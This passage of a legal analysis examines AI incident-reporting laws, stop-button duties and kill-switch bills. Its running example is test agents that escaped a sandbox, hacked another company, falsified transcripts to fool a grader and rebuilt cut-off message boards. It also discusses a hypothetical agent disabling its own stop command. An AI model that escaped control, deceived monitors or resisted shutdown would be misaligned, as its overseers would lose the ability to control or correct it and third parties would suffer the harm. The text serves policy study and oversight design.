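| Test results and incident reports | The developer | What the developer knew about shutdown resistance | Only if it could reach the developer's systems |
| Staff messages | Both companies | What people knew and decided | Only if it could reach them |

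The storage log would be the best evidence of what happened to the files, because neither defendant controls it. Hugging Face's records serve the same purpose in the OpenAI case. But a claimant would need the test results and staff messages to prove fault. The Alabama Attorney General has asked OpenAI to identify every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the related documents.

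The American hearsay rule, which bars many statements made outside court, would probably not bar the agent's written reasoning, because the rule covers statements by people. Anyone relying on that reasoning as evidence would still have to show that the transcript was genuine, and nobody could cross-examine the agent.

The main advantage of a model's written reasoning as evidence is that the model wrote it at the time. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the grader and found none, even though many showed an intent to falsify their actions. The agents seemed to assume that the grader would not read their reasoning. A model may write something different if it expects a monitor or a court to read it, so this kind of evidence could be less reliable in a later case.

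An agent's written reasoning deserves the most weight where an independent record supports it. If the freight company's agent wrote that it was about to overwrite a folder, and the storage log shows that the folder changed moments later, a court can safely rely on both. But if the agent wrote that it disabled the stop command because it thought the message was fake, neither a storage log nor a later test of the model can confirm that this was its reason.

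## Duties to report a loss of control

OpenAI published its reports on the July attack voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report certain events to the state, but lawyers and officials disagree about whether the attack was one of them. Unlike a damages claim, a reporting duty does not require proof that the company was careless or that the agents' acts were its own, only that the event fits the legal definition.

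### California's four triggers

SB 53 covers any person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the text on CounselStack, such a developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
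2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

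The July attack injured nobody, and nothing published suggests losses near $1 billion, so the first three triggers do not apply. They would not cover the freight company's agent either, because overwriting a clinic's files injures nobody. If the agent had falsely told the employee that it had stopped, the fourth trigger would still not apply, because it requires deception of the developer, not the freight company. This gap is odd, because a false report to a customer can reveal the same dangerous tendency.

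### Applying the fourth trigger to the July attack

The fourth reporting trigger in California's AI law requires no injury, and its exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in stating that developers must report only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

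In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the wording more carefully but still concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They found every element of the duty uncertain. However, they wrote in July, a month before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, and some of the later evidence supports a duty to report.

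The first requirement is a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Arnold and Llerena treat both of OpenAI's models as frontier models, but they noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues have since found falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts. OpenAI could reply that those agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader and seldom wrote about hiding from people. But OpenAI used the grader to check their work, so a court might well treat deceiving it as deceiving the company.

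The deception must also be used "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The agents certainly defeated the sandbox, OpenAI's most important control, but they did so by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deceptive. The falsified transcripts were deceptive, but OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests, so the agents had no monitor to fool. The state would have to argue that a transcript is a form of monitoring because the company relies on it to learn what its agents did. That is a sensible reading, although the falsifications investigators found were small trials.

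#### The evaluation exception

The conduct must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met, since the test did not aim to produce deception or an attack on a real company. OpenAI might answer that a hacking test invites a model to get around security by any trick that works. That answer is hard to reconcile with the test's instructions, which named one piece of software and one permitted method.

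The exception is useful because researchers often try to get a model to deceive them to learn whether it will, and a developer that had to report every time the model did so would have a reason to run fewer of these tests. But the exception does not necessarily cover everything a model does during a test. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will lie to a simulated manager, and the model also alters the real log of the test. The researchers set out to elicit only the lie, so the exception may not cover the altered log.

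The exception applies only to the fourth trigger. If an escaped test agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, running an evaluation would not excuse the developer from reporting a loss of control. Under the statute, developers' reports also include whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the duty clearly extends to models that nobody outside the company can use.

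#### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more dangerous, and an attack with no injuries and limited financial loss falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The contrary reading relies on the statute's reference to a risk, which can increase before anyone suffers serious harm. The agents carried out autonomous cyberattacks and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute lists as dangerous conduct. They also gained administrator-level access at a company whose models many other organizations download, so it is easy to imagine a worse result. Whether the risk "increased" also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed at the start of July, an attack that surprised the company must have raised its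 estimate of the risk.

The main weakness of this reading is that the model must deceive its developer *in a manner* that demonstrates the increased risk, and the agents' deception was much less alarming than their hacking. False log entries meant for a grader are weak evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. The state could argue that the deception and the hacking were one course of conduct, but OpenAI would probably have the better argument on the text. On the public evidence, a duty to report was arguable but unlikely.

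California's emergency officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. Snow's opinion does not bind a court, and it came before the investigators disclosed the falsified transcripts.

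Even the deadline would be open to dispute. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, which would make a report due by 4 August. But deception is part of what makes this event reportable, and investigators learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit. OpenAI could therefore argue that the 15 days started later.

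Arnold and Llerena criticize the law as circular. A report is meant to prompt an investigation, but a developer may not know whether its model deceived it, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, until somebody has investigated. They would require reports of events that could change how the government or the public understands the risks, such as an unexpected hacking capability or a failure of safeguards. Developers would have to report a loss of control or the theft of model weights even if no harm followed. This would produce many more reports, but Arnold and Llerena answer that existing reports are so brief that they take little work, and that less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

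OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now also supports strengthening it, and asked California to do so in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena report that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so an attack like July's would raise the same doubts in all three states. Illinois goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

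The federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is broader because it keeps the four triggers but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House with four colleagues from both parties.

| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
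| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours in California | 24 hours |
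| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation in California; in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

Because the federal bill's penalty is daily, a report that was 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million. In California, the penalty would be at most $1 million if a court treated the late report as one violation. According to the law firm O'Melveny, California's penalties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer must still report, but it does not face the same penalty if it fails to do so.

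The July attack would very probably count as a loss of control under the federal bill, because OpenAI's agents had left the sandbox and the company could not direct or stop them while it was unaware of what they were doing. But the bill does not define the term, so it is unclear how many of OpenAI's other alleged losses of control would count.

The 72 hours would start once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June was a loss of control, a report would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If the 72 hours had started when responders found the break-in on 5 July, the report would have been due on the day the agents got back onto the internet. An early report might have led an official to ask why the tests were about to resume, though it would not necessarily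 have prevented the attack.

A duty to report every escape encourages developers to build models that do not try to escape. But like negligence law, it also gives them a reason not to look closely for escapes, so it works best alongside a duty to monitor.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own incident-reporting duties against AI developers, including those in all three state laws. That may not happen soon. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill, H.R. 9925, since the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Like the liability bills before Congress, H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

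### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Models with systemic risk are those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

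A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The list includes neither loss of control nor deceiving a developer, so an agent that escaped, did no harm and returned to its task would fall outside the definition. The last item might cover an agent that exposed people's personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

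The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that OpenAI and other developers have signed to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It deals with loss of control mainly before an incident happens. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks and keep them at an acceptable level: loss of control, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

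The Code also sets tiered deadlines for a first report, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

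If the July attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, which is much more than California requires.

It is unclear whether European law applied to the attack. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider builds from the same initial training run as one model. If OpenAI developed the research model from the same training run as a model it sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the duty to report already applied. GPT-5.6 Sol is a simpler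 case if OpenAI sold it in Europe, though the company could argue that the version being tested differed from the one it sold.

The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, after the attack. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Arnold and Llerena expect European officials will soon receive information that American officials would find useful. The Act allows the Commission and member states to share this information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

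### What a report contains and who sees it

A California report can be very short. According to CounselStack, the state's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report like this could leave unanswered: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI answered many of these questions in August, but SB 53 would not have required it to.

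Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The clinic itself could therefore report the freight company's agent to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

After its review, the office may pass a report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency. It must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The reporting rules do not require the office to investigate or to warn the victim, so the state might not have told Hugging Face about the attack even if OpenAI had reported it.

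The public sees even less, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish anonymized totals each year, and the first report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the total is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing happened or developers read the definition narrowly. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

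Large developers must also send the office, usually every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could have learned something about OpenAI's research model from these summaries before the attack. But a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that unless the law also sets a minimum standard for assessments, rules of this kind reward companies for skipping them.

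The federal bill would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order one of the largest developers to undergo an outside assessment.

For now, investigators depend on other powers, such as the California Attorney General's subpoena power. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

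### Using a report in a damages suit

A confidential report may still be used as evidence in court. Its exemption from the public records law prevents a journalist from obtaining it from the state, but a claimant can demand the developer's own copy in discovery, and the reporting section of SB 53 does not bar its use as evidence. The hearsay rule would not help the developer much, because American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. A judge could still restrict who sees any trade secrets.

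The most damaging part of a report would probably be the explanation of why the event qualified. To report under the fourth trigger, a developer has to tell the state that its model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It could then hardly claim that the next similar event was unforeseeable. The report would be weaker evidence that the developer was careless the first time, since a careful company can also lose control of a model. Even so, the developer's lawyers have a reason to read the trigger narrowly and advise that no report is due.

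In other fields, Congress has limited the use of incident reports in court. Claimants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a damages suit. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure protects the reports that companies must file from discovery and use at trial, but litigants can still prove the underlying facts by other means. The FRONTIER bill gives incident reports no such protection. It exempts outside assessments, but not incident reports, from federal freedom of information requests, so a developer would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep its reports from being released.

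Similar protection for AI incident reports would harm claimants fairly little, because they could still obtain the logs, test results and staff messages. It would also remove one reason for developers to stay silent, although a report would still attract regulators' attention.

Failing to report an escape also carries risks. A claimant who found evidence of the escape in the developer's internal messages could present the failure to report to a jury as concealment, and might use it to support a claim for punitive damages. In the EU, the customer who lost her family photographs could ask a court under the product liability directive to order the developer to disclose its incident report.

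## Duties to keep a system stoppable and powers to stop it

Even if OpenAI had told California that its agents had escaped, SB 53 would not have let the state order the test to stop. According to Perez, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports but give nobody the authority to interrupt a model. A court can issue an injunction, but somebody has to know about the danger and sue first.

A law can require a developer to build a means of stopping its system, require someone to use it, or let an authority order a stop. A working stop button is not enough if nobody presses it, as an accident at a station near Boston showed in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. An employee then stopped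 the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

OpenAI was in a similar position on 27 June. Its staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run, but no AI law specified when they had to, and the on-call team advised against stopping it. The freight company's employee did decide to stop the agent, but the command failed.

### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend their use of the system if they have reason to think that following the provider's instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

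No public authority can stop an AI system directly. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it. But they may give the company up to 15 working days to comply, and the freight company's agent could finish its job in far less time.

The Act does not specify how reliable the stop button must be. A provider whose agent occasionally disables it could argue that Article 14 requires only proportionate measures and that no machine stops every time. That argument suits random failures, but an agent may be most likely to interfere when it is close to finishing a task. One of the Act's recitals states that a system should have built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". A recital does not bind a court, but this one strongly suggests that a stop button the agent can disable does not comply.

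A model that tries to resist shutdown may still be part of a compliant system. As Perez explains, a model only produces output, and ordinary software carries out its requests. If that software has no permission to change the stop setting, the model's attempt to change it fails. Nannini and colleagues similarly identify the need to enforce limits on an agent's permissions outside the model as a compliance problem specific to agents. The provider therefore has to show that the stop button works even if the model resists, rather than prove that the model will never resist, which nobody can currently do.

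"Safe state" is also undefined. If someone halts the freight company's agent halfway through merging two records, the result may be worse than either original. Similarly, abruptly cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent, so operators shut plants down in a planned order. A stopped agent may also leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems are still carrying out.

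A European technical standard on human oversight may settle some of this. It was still a confidential draft in April 2026, when Nannini and colleagues reported that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 and the Act's logging duties now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of high-risk system, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives providers longer to prepare and the standards committee time to finish. If the committee is late, the dates will not move again automatically, because lawmakers dropped a plan to link the deadlines to the standards, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on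 the Digital Omnibus* explains.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered the model's training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled, so a developer that had published its model's weights would not have had to shut down copies it didn't control. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too.

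Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size regardless of how risky their uses were. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, imposes no shutdown duty.

SB 1047 might have made little difference in July 2026. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but it did not know they were attacking Hugging Face. A written shutdown plan would have helped only if its reasons to stop had included something staff had already seen, such as agents taking over an internal server.

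### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would add a power to order a stop. It covers companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

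The Secretary could order a company to do any of these things after one of four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
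- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Unintended conduct is the only kind that must cause harm to count as a covered incident. If the freight company's agent ran on a large enough model, disabling the stop command would count even if the clinic had lost nothing. Merely ignoring the command might not, because continuing to run is arguably neither sabotage nor interference. The order must be proportionate, so the Secretary could suspend the freight company's account but would have trouble justifying a shutdown for every customer.

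#### The exception for tests

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. This federal exception covers every structured test, whereas California's reporting law excuses deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI would say that ExploitGym was a structured test. The government could reply that the attack took place outside the test because the agents had left the sandbox, and that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI might win.

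That would be an awkward result, because the bill's sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, promotes it by pointing to such attacks. In August he said that advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The drafters could fix the problem by limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

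#### Penalties and a 30-day loophole

A company that broke the general rules could owe up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions is $20 million a day, so ignoring an order for a week could cost $140 million.

However, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A stop mechanism that the model can disable looks much like a technical defect. Read literally, the exception would excuse a company that failed to carry out an emergency order because its model had disabled the mechanism, if the company fixed the mechanism within 30 days of discovering the defect. Congress probably intends to forgive small mistakes, but it should exclude emergency orders from the exception.

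#### Status

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) with Lieu, a Democrat, on 23 July 2026. Perez reported in early October that it had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Korea's emergency shutdown and Perez's survey of forty instruments

South Korea already has a power of this kind, in a general 2020 law on information technology. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, user or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company that never built one might cite its absence as good cause. The power would not have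 covered the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack threatened nobody's life or body.

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Most of the seven require suspending a service or a customer's right to use it. One Californian law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. Only the EU AI Act, the Korean law of 2020 and Vietnam's AI law provide for stopping a running AI system. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets government agencies order a suspension.

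Company policies do not fill the gap. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances, but do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez examined what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez resolved their disagreements, mostly by set rules, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

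Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%. Companies, courts, agencies and infrastructure providers carried out 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the systems carried out the other 32.

The 80% figure partly reflects how Perez defines a stop. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count, so a fatal car crash is an unstopped incident even if the maker takes every similar car off the road the next day. The database also over-represents failures, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed changing.

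Perez judged that a stop was possible but missing in 632 incidents, and that in 506 of these the missing element was legal authority, not technology. That finding is weaker than it looks because one rule automatically classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. For systems that act with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in five. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents.

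The database therefore contains little about systems that resist being stopped. Perez found two examples. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither closely resembles an agent disabling its stop command, and the data end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

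### A duty at each place where an agent can be stopped

Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, often under the control of different companies:

| Where to act | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Other systems carry out instructions already sent |
| The agent's access to tools | The deployer | The agent finds another tool or route |
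| The server running the agent's software | The deployer or a cloud company | The software starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's software keeps running, with requests already issued |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Records are lost, and effects elsewhere remain |

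Under Perez's proposal, whoever controls each place would have to maintain a means of stopping the agent and use it when ordered. The companies would agree on a binding plan before deployment. An agency could also order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt particular agents if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm.

A shared plan would have helped the clinic by naming a contact and a deadline for responding. After the stop command failed, the storage company could have cut off the agent's access, or the developer could have blocked the freight company's account. But the employee may not have known whom to call, and neither company had promised to answer within minutes.

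The July attack suggests a seventh place for the list, the agents' communication channels, which Perez acknowledges leaving out. OpenAI cut off the first message board, but the agents soon built another.

Adding ways to stop an agent also gives outsiders more to misuse. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. A stop system therefore has to check who is giving the order, and the agent should have no part in that check. The system also needs protection from attack. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely.

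### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American government has already caused one major AI shutdown, even though it had no dedicated power to order one. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

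The government was concerned about a method that people could use to get around the models' safeguards. The models themselves had not resisted anybody. The government did not publish the order, state its legal basis or disclose a specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

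These objections are about due process. A company should know which law applies to it and what evidence it must answer, and it should be able to ask someone independent to review the decision. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, but it is a poor reason for withholding the legal basis afterwards.

The AI Kill Switch Act would meet some of the objections. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide, after which the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, which is sensible if an agent is attacking a hospital but expensive if the government is wrong. The bill requires the Secretary to explain the decision to Congress but does not expressly require an explanation to the company.

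Courts can also reject a shutdown order for being too broad. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, a federal judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Anthropic's case is less clear because the order formally covered only foreign nationals, and the wider shutdown resulted from how the company's own systems worked.

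### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI described a much faster way to stop its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that a central system could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. At the July message board's average pace, agents would have posted only about five messages and files in that time.

But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI's responders did not begin stopping the test until 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A faster switch would have saved almost none of that time. The system halts only the model's output, so a program that an agent had already started on another company's server could keep running. If the freight company ran an open model on its own machines, it could not use OpenAI's system at all.

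The figure still gives a regulator some idea of what is technically possible. A legislature could require large developers to reach a similar speed, test it regularly and say in advance which alerts will trigger an order. At present OpenAI could abandon the system without breaking any of the seven binding rules that Perez found.

### What the law could require in case a stop fails

If nobody can guarantee that a stop will work, the law can also limit what an agent does before it stops. Perez suggests a compulsory delay between an instruction and any irreversible effect. A bank could hold a transfer before completing it, and a storage company could keep deleted or overwritten files recoverable for a time. A 30-day recovery period would have saved the clinic's records even though the stop command failed. Such delays have drawbacks, particularly where speed matters or privacy law requires prompt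 deletion, so Perez would apply them only to actions that could do serious harm.

Backups help only if the agent cannot reach them, so Perez would have institutions keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or supplying water. Otherwise, an official might hesitate to stop a dangerous system because too many people depended on it. Perez also proposes that equipment such as a connected oven have a manual control that anyone present could use without a password.

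An AI system needs to be isolated after it is stopped as well as before. In 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters putting out a fire in the locomotive shut down its engine, which gradually released the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains. A comparable rule for AI might require a company to cancel a stopped agent's credentials and scheduled tasks, and to preserve its records where no other agent could alter them. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only part of this, by requiring a company to preserve the model's weights and operating data.

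The bill also sets no conditions for switching a model back on, and Perez found no AI law that specifies who may approve a restart or what evidence is required. Aviation law has such rules for grounded aircraft. After two crashes, the American regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban 20 months later, once it had specified the changes each aircraft needed before flying again. Anthropic's restart in 2026 took less than three weeks. The company restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the method the government had identified.

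A restart rule could have required OpenAI to test its repaired sandbox by attacking it, and to turn its monitors on, before resuming its cyber tests on 7 July. It could also have required approval from someone outside the team running the tests. The rule might have delayed the research by days or weeks. But it might have changed nothing if OpenAI could approve its own restart, because the company already believed it had fixed the problem.
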